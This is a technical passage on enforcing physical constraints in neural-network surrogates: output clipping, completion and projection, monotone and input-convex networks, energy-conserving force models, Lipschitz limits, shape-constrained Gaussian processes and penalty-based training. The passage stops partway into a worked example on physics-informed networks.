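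van de Plassche, Citrin and colleagues (2019), in *Fast modelling of turbulent transport in fusion plasmas using neural networks*, avoided this in QLKNN, a surrogate for the turbulence code QuaLiKiz that they trained on 300 million flux calculations. For each type of turbulence, one network predicts a leading flux and others predict ratios to it. When the ion temperature gradient drives the turbulence, the leading flux is the ion heat flux qᵢ, and the other two fluxes are

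electron heat flux = qᵢ · r₁

electron particle flux = qᵢ · r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted ratios. The program clips qᵢ at zero before multiplying, so all three fluxes vanish at the same gradient.

Clipping negative output to zero also keeps the threshold sharp. A network that has to fit the long stretch of zeros below the threshold rounds off the corner. Van de Plassche and colleagues therefore measured the fit only where QuaLiKiz predicted turbulence. In the stable region, they let the raw output go negative and penalized positive values.

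A common threshold can still be in the wrong place or missing. Van de Plassche and colleagues varied the driving gradient while keeping the other inputs fixed. Where QuaLiKiz had a threshold, the network for the leading ion heat flux had none in 4.2% of cases, and the corresponding network for another type of turbulence had none in 14.3%. Ratios are also difficult to learn when the leading flux is small, because a little noise changes them greatly. The researchers therefore discarded points with extreme ratios. This removed 69.5% of the dataset for one particle-flux ratio, and they thought the filter was probably too strict. Errors in the leading flux and a ratio also compound. If both are 5% too high, their product is about 10% too high.

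For comparison, they trained a "physics-unaware" surrogate on the same data, but without using ratios, separating the types of turbulence or modifying the loss. Its test errors were not notably high, but it reproduced the plasma simulations less well than QLKNN in almost every case. Because all three things changed at once, the comparison does not show how much the ratios contributed. In the simulations, QLKNN's temperature and density profiles differed from QuaLiKiz's by about 1% to 15%.

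Clipping can also hide evidence that a prediction is unreliable. *Neural network surrogate of QuaLiKiz using JET experimental data* (2021) describes a later version that uses a committee of networks. When the program clips the leading flux to zero, it also sets the committee's standard deviation to zero. Users who rely on disagreement among the networks to find doubtful inputs therefore need to record the standard deviation before clipping.

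### Completion

When a balance links several outputs, the network can predict all but one of them and compute the last from the balance. For three fractions, this means

y₃ = 1 − y₁ − y₂

The sum is then exactly one, apart from rounding. Several independent balances fix an equal number of outputs.

The error of the computed output is minus the sum of the other errors. If a surrogate predicts nine of ten fractions with independent errors of size σ, the tenth has a typical error of 3σ. The effect is worst when the tenth is a trace species. With σ = 0.01 and a true fraction of 0.001, the typical error is 30 times the fraction, and the result will often be negative. It is therefore better to compute a large, less sensitive quantity from the balance. Including the computed output in the training loss also helps, because the network can then learn errors that partly cancel in the sum.

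Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, made an early and careful comparison of completion, penalties and no constraint. Their networks imitated the effect of small-scale convection in a climate model of a planet covered by ocean. The network with built-in conservation predicted 214 outputs, and four fixed layers computed another four from the balances of energy, water, longwave radiation and shortwave radiation. The penalised networks minimised

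α · (mean squared imbalance) + (1 − α) · (mean squared error)

The results below are for 42 million test samples, in W²/m⁴.

| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network without constraints | 150 | 90 |
| Network with penalty, α = 0.01 | 150 | 38 |
| Network with penalty, α = 0.99 | 380 | 3.0 |
| Network with completion | 150 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

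The unconstrained network had about half the squared error of linear regression but three times its squared imbalance. The network's mean squared imbalance of 90 corresponds to roughly 9.5 W/m² per balance. Giving the imbalance penalty 99% of the weight still left about 1.7 W/m² and more than doubled the prediction error. Completion removed the imbalance with little increase in error, which was 152 before rounding, compared with 149 for the best unconstrained network.

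The computed outputs had larger errors. When Beucler and colleagues computed the heating and moistening at another height in the atmosphere instead, the extra error moved to that height. Doubling the weight of these outputs in the loss reduced their extra error but somewhat increased the error in the other outputs, and a weight of 20 raised the overall mean squared error to 240. They also compared completion during training with completion afterwards in five networks. The overall errors agreed to within 3%, but nine of the ten computed heating and moistening outputs were more accurate with completion during training.

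All the samples came from one simulated climate, and the test did not run the networks inside the climate model. Beucler and colleagues note that obeying the conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions in a warmer climate.

### Projection

Completion puts the whole correction into one output. Projection spreads it by moving the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For linear balances Ay = b with independent rows, the nearest point is

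y* = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The last bracket is the imbalance. Multiplying the formula by A gives Ay* = Ay − (Ay − b) = b, so the corrected output satisfies every balance.

If the predicted fractions are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20, they sum to 1.03. Here A = (1, 1, 1), b = 1 and AAᵀ = 3, so the formula subtracts 0.03/3 = 0.01 from each and returns 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19. Completion would keep the first two and return 0.17 for the third. Huang and Greenberg used the same formula, with one entry per grid cell, to keep the volume of water in a basin constant.

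Equal corrections are unsuitable if some outputs are much more reliable than others. If the typical errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, a builder can divide the correction in proportion to their squares, 1:1:4. The corrected outputs are then 0.495, 0.325 and 0.18. Outputs with different units also need rescaling before they are corrected.

The formula can violate another limit by making a fraction negative. Subtracting 0.01 from each of 0.70, 0.325 and 0.005 brings their sum to 1 but leaves the last fraction at −0.005. Clipping that fraction to zero raises the sum to 1.005. The builder has to use a projection that enforces both the sum and the lower bound of zero, which gives 0.6875, 0.3125 and 0.

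### Why projection cannot increase the error

If the allowed set C is closed, convex and contains the true output t, then replacing a prediction y with its projection y*, the nearest point in C, never increases the distance to t. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Bounds, linear balances and their combinations all define convex sets.

To see this, move a small fraction λ of the way from y* towards t. The new point is still in C, so it cannot be closer to y than y* is:

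|y − y* − λ(t − y*)|² ≥ |y − y*|²

Expanding the left side, cancelling the common term and dividing by λ gives

−2(y − y*)·(t − y*) + λ|t − y*|² ≥ 0

As λ shrinks to zero, this leaves (y − y*)·(t − y*) ≤ 0. Now split the original error into two parts:

|y − t|² = |y − y*|² + |y* − t|² + 2(y − y*)·(y* − t)

The last term is at least zero, so

|y* − t|² ≤ |y − t|² − |y − y*|²

The squared error therefore falls by at least the square of the correction. If the true fractions in the example are 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19, the squared error falls from 0.0005 to 0.0002, a difference equal to the squared correction, 3 × 0.01². Only the total error is guaranteed to fall, and the error in a single fraction can grow. The first fraction was exact before the projection and is off by 0.01 afterwards.

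The argument fails if the true value lies outside C, which happens when the specification is mistaken. Suppose the reference includes overlapping categories, so that the correct values are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20, which sum to 1.03. Forcing the sum to one would then make a perfect prediction wrong.

Projection can also increase the error if C is not convex. Suppose the only allowed outputs are 0 (no ignition) and 1 (ignition), and the truth is 1. A prediction of 0.4 has an error of 0.6, but projecting it to the nearest allowed value, 0, raises the error to 1. As long as C contains the truth t, the projected output y* is no further from the prediction y than t is, so by the triangle inequality the error can at most double.

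Clipping projects the output onto an interval, so it cannot increase the error at any input where the reference is within the limits. On the conversion curve, it lowers the output at x = 0.85 from 1.006 to 1 and the error from 0.020 to 0.014. Clipping can still bias an average. Suppose it never rains in a desert, and a surrogate's six-hourly rainfall predictions have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 mm. Clipping the negative values makes no prediction worse, but it raises the average prediction from zero to 0.04 mm, which adds up to about 58 mm of false rain a year.

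### Bounding layers in the AIFS weather model

A network trained with clipping in place can avoid this bias by producing raw values far below zero wherever it is dry. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted this approach in AIFS, its machine-learned forecasting system. The pre-operational version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, too much light rain, and more convective rain (the part from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain.

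Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe the bounding layers that they added in version 1.1.0. A ReLU keeps quantities such as total rainfall, humidity and solar radiation at or above zero. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 bounds total cloud cover and soil moisture. Related outputs use the same idea as the flux ratios in QLKNN:

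convective rain = min(1, max(0, z)) · total rain

Snowfall is likewise a fraction of total precipitation, and low, medium and high cloud are fractions of total cloud cover.

Networks usually predict rescaled values, and if the builder subtracts the mean before training, zero on the network's scale no longer means zero rain. Moldovan and colleagues therefore divided the variables that pass through a ReLU by their standard deviation without subtracting the mean. For convective rain and snowfall, they used the standard deviation of total precipitation.

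The new version's rainfall forecasts were about as good as the old version's forecasts made with one day less lead time. To find the cause, Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new version without the limit on total rainfall. Its skill in June to August 2023 was then similar to that of the old version. Users of the old version had already clipped its output afterwards, so most of the gain seems to come from clipping during training. The raw outputs were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near rain, which suggests that clipping helped because the network no longer had to hit zero exactly in dry places.

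The limits did not correct the averaging described earlier, because the averaged values fall within them. Observed skies are most often clear or completely overcast, but the model predicted partial cloud cover too often. It also predicted rain above 10 mm too rarely.

Clipping in training has a risk of its own. When the raw output is negative, the clipped value stays at zero if z changes slightly, so the loss gives no correction even where the true value is positive. Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, met this problem with sea ice, whose concentration is exactly zero over most of the ocean. During training, they replaced the ReLU by a "leaky" version:

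output = z if z ≥ 0, and 0.01z if z < 0

If the true value is 0.5 and the raw output z is −0.2, the squared error has a slope of about −0.01 with leaky clipping, instead of zero with strict clipping, so training can still raise the output. Forecasts used strict clipping, so they were still guaranteed to stay within bounds. Raw outputs for ice-free sea were closer to zero with leaky clipping than with strict clipping.

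Concentrations also have an upper limit, so the leak has to work there too. Hahner and colleagues give the formula as 0.01z everywhere outside the range from 0 to 1, which would make the output drop from 1 to 0.01 just above the limit. Using 1 + 0.01(z − 1) above 1 would keep the output continuous.

They also added a rule that sets ice volume, ice speed and all other ice variables to zero wherever the forecast ice concentration is zero. This reduces the errors that accumulate when the model runs on its own output. Their lower limit for sea surface temperature, 271.15 K, is less exact because the freezing point depends on salinity. In fresher water, the limit still allows temperatures below freezing.

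Version 1.1 of the deterministic model is no longer in operation, since ECMWF replaced it with version 2 on 12 May 2026.

### Layers for general constraints

Recent work builds projection into the network as a last layer, so that training takes the correction into account. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses such a layer, HardNet, for limits of the form

b₁(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b₂(x)

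which may change with the input x. HardNet has a closed formula if the rows of A(x) are independent, so there cannot be more constraints than outputs. The layer does not prevent the network from approximating any function that meets the limits. *Pinet* (2025) handles a wider range of convex sets, including intersections of several constraints.

All such projections discard information that training could use. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) points out that they map many different raw outputs to the same boundary point. If the allowed set is a square, for example, every raw output diagonally beyond a corner lands on that corner, so small changes in the raw output have no effect on the loss. The paper proposes a smooth map that sends every raw output to a different point strictly inside the set. The map keeps the gradients but, like the sigmoid, cannot return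 a value exactly on the boundary.

Nonlinear constraints are harder because the nearest allowed point seldom has a simple formula. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, approximate the constraints by linear ones near the current output, move part of the way towards satisfying them, and repeat. For a single equation c(y) = 0 whose gradient is the row vector J, a step of this kind is

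y ← y − η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ c(y)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that shortens the step.

Suppose a wind with components u and v has a known kinetic energy, so that u² + v² = 1 in suitable units. If a network predicts (0.60, 0.90), the imbalance is 0.17. With η = 1, the first step gives (0.556, 0.835) and reduces the imbalance to 0.006, and the second reduces it to about 0.00001. The specification needs a positive tolerance because the imbalance shrinks quickly but does not reach zero.

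Goertzen and colleagues prove that their method can reach any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions. In the wind example, the step fails if the network predicts (0, 0), where J is zero and the formula divides by zero. The circle of allowed winds is also not convex, so a successful correction can still increase the error. If the true wind is (1, 0) and the network predicts (−0.1, 0), the repeated steps lead to (−1, 0), which has the right energy but points in the opposite direction.

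## Networks with a guaranteed shape

Output formulas cannot secure properties that compare inputs or involve slopes. For these, the builder has to restrict the network itself.

### Monotone networks

The oldest way to make a network monotone is to keep every weight non-negative and use only non-decreasing activations (the fixed functions that units apply to their sums). If one input rises, no sum in the first layer falls, because the input enters each sum with a non-negative weight. No unit's output falls either, since the activations are non-decreasing. Those outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the same argument applies to each layer in turn. The constants b can have either sign because they only shift the sums.

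To keep the network monotone, the optimiser must not push a weight below zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, describe the usual method: the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the network uses v² or |v| as the weight. This is a hard constraint because the network is monotone for every v. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use exponentials in the same way for networks that learn a curve for each connection. If the output must be monotone in only some inputs, the builder can send the others through a separate branch, as *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

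Monotonicity also makes the rest of the specification easier to check. A monotone surrogate g of the conversion curve stays between g(0) and g(1), so two evaluations are enough to check the bounds on the whole interval. Monotonicity also limits the error between samples. If g equals f at 0.8 and 0.9, both curves stay between 0.982 and 0.989 in the gap, so they differ by at most 0.007, compared with 0.041 from the slope limits used earlier. The bound is weak where the reference is steep, and between 0 and 0.1 it is 0.39. Monotonicity is hard to verify in a network that isn't built to guarantee it. Wurm classifies the problem for ordinary ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

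### Why ReLU units fail on the conversion curve

The ReLU never decreases, which suits a network whose output must not decrease, but it is also convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex in its inputs. It cannot reproduce the conversion curve, which is concave, climbing steeply and then levelling off.

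A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The line from the start of the conversion curve to its end passes 0.48 below the curve at x = 0.32. A convex surrogate therefore has a maximum error of at least 0.24, however long it trains. The straight line 0.24 + 0.993x achieves this minimum, as it is 0.24 too high at both ends and 0.24 too low at x = 0.32. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that the fit can be arbitrarily poor for a suitably chosen increasing function.

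Turning the ReLU upside down gives min(0, z), which also never falls but is concave. One hidden layer of such units can join all eleven samples of the conversion curve:

g(x) = 0.993 + Σ aᵢ min(0, x − tᵢ)

with tᵢ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and every aᵢ positive. Each unit contributes a slope of aᵢ to the left of tᵢ and nothing to the right. The slope of the whole network therefore falls in steps from 3.93 to 0.044, and is zero beyond x = 1. This surrogate meets both lines of the specification and stays at 0.993 for all later times, whereas the ReLU version exceeded 1 after x = 1.15.

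A network built only from min(0, z) is always concave, so it fails on an S-shaped curve. Sartor and colleagues alternate the two kinds of unit from layer to layer. Two units in sequence then make a step:

max(0, 1 + min(0, αx − ½))

This function is 0 for small x, 1 for large x and a ramp in between that steepens as α grows. Steps of different heights and positions add up to any rising curve. Sartor and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, three hidden layers with alternating units can match a rising function at any finite set of points, to any accuracy. Ordinary ReLUs also suffice if every weight is zero or negative and the network has at least four layers.

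Bounded activations such as the sigmoid are another remedy, because they are convex on one side and concave on the other. Their flat ends slow training, and a network built from them cannot reproduce a trend that continues beyond the data. The second drawback is harmless for a conversion, which has a ceiling. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that uses convex, concave and bounded versions of one activation. The results of Sartor and colleagues suggest that the bounded version may be unnecessary.

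### Convex networks for stored energy

Some references are convex, and an input-convex network guarantees this shape without forcing the output to rise. It uses convex, non-decreasing activations and non-negative weights between layers. Weights on the original inputs can have either sign, both in the first layer and in direct connections to later layers, because a weighted sum of the inputs is linear and therefore convex. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is |x|, which is convex but falls before it rises.

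Engineers use these networks to model elastic materials such as rubber, which store energy when deformed and return it when released. The network outputs the stored energy, and its derivative with respect to the strain gives the stress. *Condensed Stein Variational Gradient Descent for Uncertainty Quantification of Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the net work over a closed cycle of strain is then zero. The derivative has to be smooth, so softplus units work better than ReLUs, which would make the stress jump at every kink.

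Engineers want the energy function to have a polyconvex shape. An energy is polyconvex if it can be written as a convex function of the matrix that describes the local deformation, the matrix's cofactors and its determinant, which track changes in length, area and volume respectively. Under suitable growth conditions, polyconvexity guarantees that a loaded part has a state of lowest energy for the simulation to find.

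Networks for materials usually take invariants as inputs, which are measures of deformation that do not depend on how the part is turned. The energy must be both convex and non-decreasing in these invariants, because convexity alone does not ensure that it is convex in the quantities they are computed from. For example, if u = x² is an invariant, the energy −u is convex in u because it is a straight line, but −x² is not convex in x. *Consistent machine learning for topology optimization with microstructure-dependent neural network material models* (2024) exempts only the volume ratio from the non-decreasing requirement, since this ratio is the determinant itself. The energy must also be zero at rest, which convexity does not guarantee. Subtracting the network's output for the undeformed material corrects this without changing the energy's shape.

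Polyconvexity is sufficient but not necessary for a lowest-energy state to exist, and some valid material laws lack it. In *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), the data come from a rubber law that is not polyconvex. A network that enforced polyconvexity could not reproduce such a law exactly.

### Forces from a single energy

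The same idea makes the forces between atoms consistent. The network outputs one energy E for the whole arrangement, and the program computes the forces as F = −∇E by automatic differentiation, the procedure that also supplies the slopes for training. The work done along a path from arrangement A to arrangement B is then

∫ F · dr = E(A) − E(B)

The work is zero on a closed path because A and B are the same point. This holds even if E is inaccurate, so the construction does not remove false minima. If E stays the same when the whole molecule moves, the forces also add up to zero.

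Computing forces by differentiation takes longer than predicting them directly with a network. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) puts the running time at two to three times as long and the training time at about three times as long. Direct prediction is therefore attractive when a simulation needs millions of steps.

A tester can measure how far direct forces are from being the slope of any energy. If F is a gradient, its matrix of derivatives J is symmetric, which means that moving atom a changes the force on atom b exactly as moving b changes the force on a. Bigi and colleagues divide the size of the antisymmetric part by the size of the whole:

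λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

λ is 0 for consistent forces and 1 for forces with no consistent part. For example, turning every force on an atom on a spring by 0.05 radians, or about 3°, makes each force wrong by 5% and gives a λ of 0.05. On a circular path, the sideways part of the force does work equal to 63% of the spring's stored energy in each lap.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports a simulation with forces turned by this angle. The energies were exact, but the system gained 3.3 eV in 800 femtoseconds. Running the simulation forwards and then backwards did not expose the fault, because the atoms retraced their path to machine precision, as they do under any force that depends only on their positions. Testers therefore have to check the total energy for drift.

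Trained models have smaller asymmetries, but the effect is still large. Bigi and colleagues found λ between 0.004 and 0.032 for four direct models of water. In a simulation that should have conserved energy, the model with the smallest λ heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond. At that rate, water at 300 K would reach its normal boiling point in about ten picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct model not trained on this dataset, heated it ten times faster.

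A low force error does not rule out such drift. In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), Fu, Wood and colleagues trained versions of one network, eSEN, on inorganic crystals and on organic molecules, then ran 100-picosecond simulations. The force errors below are in meV/Å.

| Version of eSEN | Crystals | Molecules | Conserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
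| Gradient of the energy | 43.96 | 6.36 | Yes |
| Direct forces | 43.62 | 10.98 | No |
| Gradient, limited number of neighbours | 44.11 | 6.52 | No |
| Gradient, no smooth cutoff | 44.69 | 6.33 | No |

On crystals, the direct version had a slightly lower force error than the gradient version, but its energy drifted. The last two rows show that taking the gradient is not enough either. If a network uses only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, its energy jumps when one atom replaces another among them. If an atom's influence does not fade smoothly to zero at the cutoff distance, the derivatives of the energy jump there. These jumps cause errors in a simulation with finite time steps but barely change the average force error.

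*From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested a network on seven molecules. The network conserved energy when it computed forces from the gradient of its predicted energy and used a smoothed nearest-neighbour list. It failed to conserve energy when it used gradient forces with an ordinary list, or when it predicted forces directly. *EquiFiLM* (2026) also used gradient forces and reports an energy drift over 1.5 picoseconds of 0.004 meV per atom within its training range and 0.010 meV per atom outside it. The time step made the total energy oscillate within a band about 0.18 meV per atom wide, so a run this short cannot distinguish the drift from zero.

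A thermostat, which adds or removes heat, can hold a drifting simulation at the right temperature, but Bigi and colleagues found that this has side effects. A strong thermostat acting on each atom slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancelled the speed advantage of direct forces. A gentler thermostat acting on the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature right but left the oxygen atoms 10 K too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 K too cold.

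The case for direct forces is stronger when relaxing a structure, since the task ends once the forces are small. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses separate networks for energy and forces, relaxed structures better than a leading conservative model. Direct prediction can also speed up simulation and training. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to predict both direct and conservative forces, then ran simulations using the direct forces at each step and a correction from the gradient at every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run was only about 20% slower than with direct forces alone. Fu and colleagues began training with direct forces and switched to the gradient later, which cut training time by 40%.

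### Limits on steepness

A builder can also fix a network's Lipschitz constant in advance. The weight matrix of each layer stretches distances by at most a certain factor, its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases them. The constant of the whole network is therefore at most the product of the norms. Dividing every matrix whose norm exceeds 1 by that norm, and multiplying the final output by L, gives

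|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for every setting of the weights.

If the slope limit L is too low, the surrogate can't fit the reference well. The conversion curve starts with a slope of 5. With L = 2, the surrogate can rise by at most 0.367 between x = 0 and x = 0.183, while the reference rises by 0.6. The surrogate must therefore be off by at least 0.117 at one or both of these points.

Even a correct limit can restrict a ReLU network too much, because the product of the norms often overestimates the steepness. The network for |x| described above has weights (1, −1) in its first layer and (1, 1) in its second. Each layer's norm is √2, so the product is 2, although the slope of |x| never exceeds 1. To represent |x| with these weights, the builder has to set L to 2.

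A steepness limit does not make the conversion surrogate admissible, because the faulty surrogate has a slope of at most 5.63 and a limit of 5.63 would still allow all its violations. But the limit can help build a monotone network. If n(x) has Lipschitz constant L, its slope is never below −L, so n(x) + Lx never falls. Sartor and colleagues note that existing monotone networks of this type depend on very specific activations.

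In a closed loop, each step multiplies the existing error by at most the limit L, which takes the place of λ in the earlier formula, so the accumulated error stays bounded if L is below 1. An L below 1 only suits references that damp small differences. Under constant outside conditions, it makes every run settle towards the same steady state, so such a network could not reproduce weather, in which small differences grow.

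### Gaussian processes with a shape

A Gaussian process is a statistical surrogate that gives a probability distribution over curves instead of a single curve. Each curve drawn from it is one possible fit to the data, and the spread of the draws shows the uncertainty. An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't constrain the shape of its curves, so they can dip between measurements.

Zhang, Everink and Jørgensen (2025), in *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints*, distinguish two remedies, one of which requires a non-negative slope at a finite set of virtual points, where no measurement is needed. Smoothness then makes dips elsewhere less likely, but they are still possible. For example, the faulty conversion surrogate has a positive slope at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so virtual points there would not reveal any of the three stretches where it falls.

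The other remedy restricts the coefficients of a set of basis functions. If every function Iₘ never falls and every weight wₘ is at least zero, then

f(x) = Σ wₘ Iₘ(x)

never falls anywhere in the range they cover. With either remedy, the distribution no longer has a simple formula and the program has to sample it, which takes longer. The number of virtual points or basis functions also grows rapidly with the number of inputs.

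In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, Navabi and Takoudis (2026) tested how the shape constraint affects a model's estimates. They used five kinds of curve that rise from zero to a plateau, including one with the same formula as the conversion curve. Each model chose 15 of its 20 noisy measurements, then estimated the curve and the input at which it reaches 95% of its plateau. They repeated this 50 times for each curve.

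The monotone model combined basis functions with non-negative weights, so each draw crossed the 95% level exactly once, which guaranteed a well-defined reading. In 70% of fits, the average curve of the comparable unconstrained Gaussian process dipped somewhere, and a curve that dips can cross the level several times.

Guaranteeing monotonicity did not by itself improve accuracy. With the plateau at 1, the average error was 0.078 for the monotone model and 0.049 for the Gaussian process. The monotone model had 25 basis functions and fit the noise, because a curve that never falls can still bend too often. When Navabi and Takoudis added a penalty on roughness, its error dropped to 0.039. Much of its advantage over the Gaussian process then came from better choices of where to measure. Given the same measurements, the Gaussian process had an error only 7% higher.

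Making the Gaussian process's curves monotone after fitting did not help. Navabi and Takoudis replaced each curve with the nearest one that never falls, and the error stayed the same. The intervals for the 95% input should contain the true value in 95% of runs. They did so in 64% of runs before this correction and 61% after it, compared with 94% for the monotone model with the roughness penalty. The corrected curves were still too close together. Part of the difference between the two models arose because the Gaussian process treated its fitted settings, such as smoothness, as known.

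A unique reading can still be imprecise. On the curve with the conversion formula, the slope at the 95% point is only 0.075 per second, so a fit that is 0.04 too low there gives a reading of about 2.5 seconds instead of 2. All the measurements were simulated, so the study does not test the method on real experimental errors.

### Combining shapes and their costs

Whether a shape survives depends on what the builder does with the network's output afterwards.

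| Operation on the output g | Still never falls | Still convex |
|---|---|---|
| Add two such networks | Yes | Yes |
| exp(g), softplus, or max(0, g) | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid, or min(1, g) | Yes | No |
| Shift several outputs equally to restore their sum | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

For the conversion curve, a monotone network followed by a sigmoid therefore satisfies both lines of the specification. The last row is a common source of error. If one fraction stays at 0.3 while another rises, the correction that restores the sum lowers the first, even if the specification requires it never to fall.

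How much a guaranteed shape worsens the fit depends on whether the reference really has that shape. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, fitted 100 noisy observations of a curve that rises except for a slight decline in the middle. An unconstrained network had an average error of 0.078, but its slope was negative at 24% of the checked points. A monotone network had an error of 0.085 and no violations in any of 100 runs, and took about a fifth longer to train. The difference of 0.007 doesn't measure only lost accuracy, because an unconstrained network can lower its error on the observations by fitting their noise. Part of the difference may also come from the decline, which no monotone network can reproduce.

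Enforcing convexity reduced accuracy more in the same study. On convex functions of two to five inputs, the input-convex network always stayed convex but had a larger error than the unconstrained network in every case. Wiedemann and colleagues link this to the slow training of input-convex networks, so the guarantee can reduce accuracy even when the reference function has the guaranteed shape.

Modelers can make a network both monotone and convex by making all its weights non-negative, as they do for stored energies. Many other combinations of properties have no ready-made network. *Debiased Machine Learning* lists several from economics, including supermodularity, which requires that raising one input never reduces the benefit of raising another.

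## Loss terms and added training data

Many properties have no ready-made output formula or network structure that enforces them. In these cases, builders add a penalty for violations to the training loss, or add training data where the surrogate is weak. Both methods change which network the optimiser is likely to find, but neither guarantees that the finished surrogate is admissible.

### How a penalty works

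The general form of the loss is

loss = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + λ · (1/m) Σ max(0, c(zⱼ))²

The first sum is the data error at the n samples. The second sum covers m penalty points, where c(zⱼ) is the size of the violation at point zⱼ and λ sets the weight given to violations. If the property involves only g, the penalty points need no reference runs, so m can be much larger than n.

At each step, the optimiser follows the data gradient plus λ times the penalty gradient. If some setting of the weights makes both terms zero, they need not conflict in the end, and λ mainly affects how training gets there. Otherwise, training settles where the two gradients cancel. Suppose a noisy reference value is −0.02 at an input where the output y must not be negative. For negative y, the loss there is (y + 0.02)² + λy², which is smallest at

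y = −0.02/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the violation halves, and with λ = 99 it shrinks to 0.0002. No finite λ removes it, because the slope of a squared penalty approaches zero as the violation does. An unsquared penalty, λ · max(0, −y), has a constant slope and brings y to exactly zero once λ reaches 0.04. In a real network, many inputs share the same weights, so even an unsquared penalty doesn't guarantee admissible output.

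### Penalty points that miss every violation

For the conversion curve, the builder might penalise falling slopes with max(0, −g′(zⱼ))² at the ten midpoints 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, which lie as far as possible from the samples. The slope error, 0.2π cos(10πx), is zero at every midpoint, so the surrogate has the same slope as the reference there. That slope is positive, so the penalty is zero for any λ. The data error at the eleven samples is also zero. The loss is therefore as low as it can be, even though the curve falls on about 23% of the interval.

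Penalty points at the samples would have exposed the fault, since the slope is −0.57 at x = 0.9, but a builder cannot know in advance that they will. Drawing new random points at every training step is safer. Ten random points miss all the falling stretches about 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰), and missing them at every step soon becomes very unlikely. Small violation regions remain a problem when there are many inputs. For example, 10,000 steps of 1,000 points each put only about ten points in a region that fills one millionth of the input box, which is probably too few to correct it.

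In *Physics-guided neural network with an asymmetric safety loss for fire resistance prediction*, Poudel and Kandel added slope penalties to a surrogate that predicts how many minutes an insulated concrete beam with fibre-reinforced strengthening survives a fire. The predicted time must not fall as the insulation becomes thicker or deeper or the adhesive more heat-tolerant, and must not rise with the insulation's conductivity or with either of two measures of load. They raised each of these six inputs by a quarter of a standard deviation and counted the beams whose prediction moved the wrong way by more than half a minute. An ordinary network failed for 67.7% of beams and their full model for 6.6%, so a designer could still get the wrong answer when checking whether thicker insulation helps. The penalties did not reduce accuracy: with an ordinary data loss, R² was 0.877 with them and 0.870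 without.

Penalty points can also lie where there are no data. A beam loaded to its full capacity fails almost at once in a fire, but the simulations only covered loads up to 73.5% of capacity. Poudel and Kandel placed penalty points between 100% and 150% and penalised predictions outside 0 to 5 minutes. The lower limit matters because their general penalty on negative times acted only at the training inputs, so it would not have penalised a prediction of minus 100 minutes for an overloaded beam.

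Penalties can also lead training to a useless solution. A network that returns the same time for every beam satisfies all six slope conditions, and a network with random initial weights starts close to that state. Poudel and Kandel therefore increased the penalties gradually from zero over the first 30 passes through the data.

### Training on slopes

If the reference supplies derivatives, the builder can train on them directly, a method called Sobolev training. For one input, the loss is

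loss = (1/n) Σ [(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + μ(g′(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))²]

where μ sets the weight of the slope errors. At each of the eleven samples, the conversion surrogate has a slope error of 0.63, so this loss would expose the fault immediately. At the ten midpoints, it would find no slope error at all.

A surrogate can match the reference's values and slopes at every sample and still give inadmissible output between samples. For example, a surrogate with the error 0.02 sin²(10πx) matches both at all eleven samples. Between neighboring samples, its output rises to 0.02 above the reference, and at x = 0.85 and 0.95 it exceeds 1.

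Derivative data are especially useful for interatomic potentials, because a density functional theory calculation can supply forces along with the energy. One calculation on 32 atoms gives one energy and 96 force components. For other simulations, the builder may have to estimate the derivatives from extra runs at nearby inputs, which amplifies any noise in the reference data.

### Physics-informed networks

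When the reference solves a known differential equation, the builder can penalise the amount by which the surrogate fails to satisfy it, called the residual. A network trained in this way is a physics-informed neural network, or PINN. The conversion curve solves f′ = 5(1 − f) with f(0) = 0, so the residual is

r(x) = g′(x) − 5(1 − g(x))

and the loss can be g(0)² plus λ times the mean of r² at the penalty points, with no reference runs. For the faulty surrogate,

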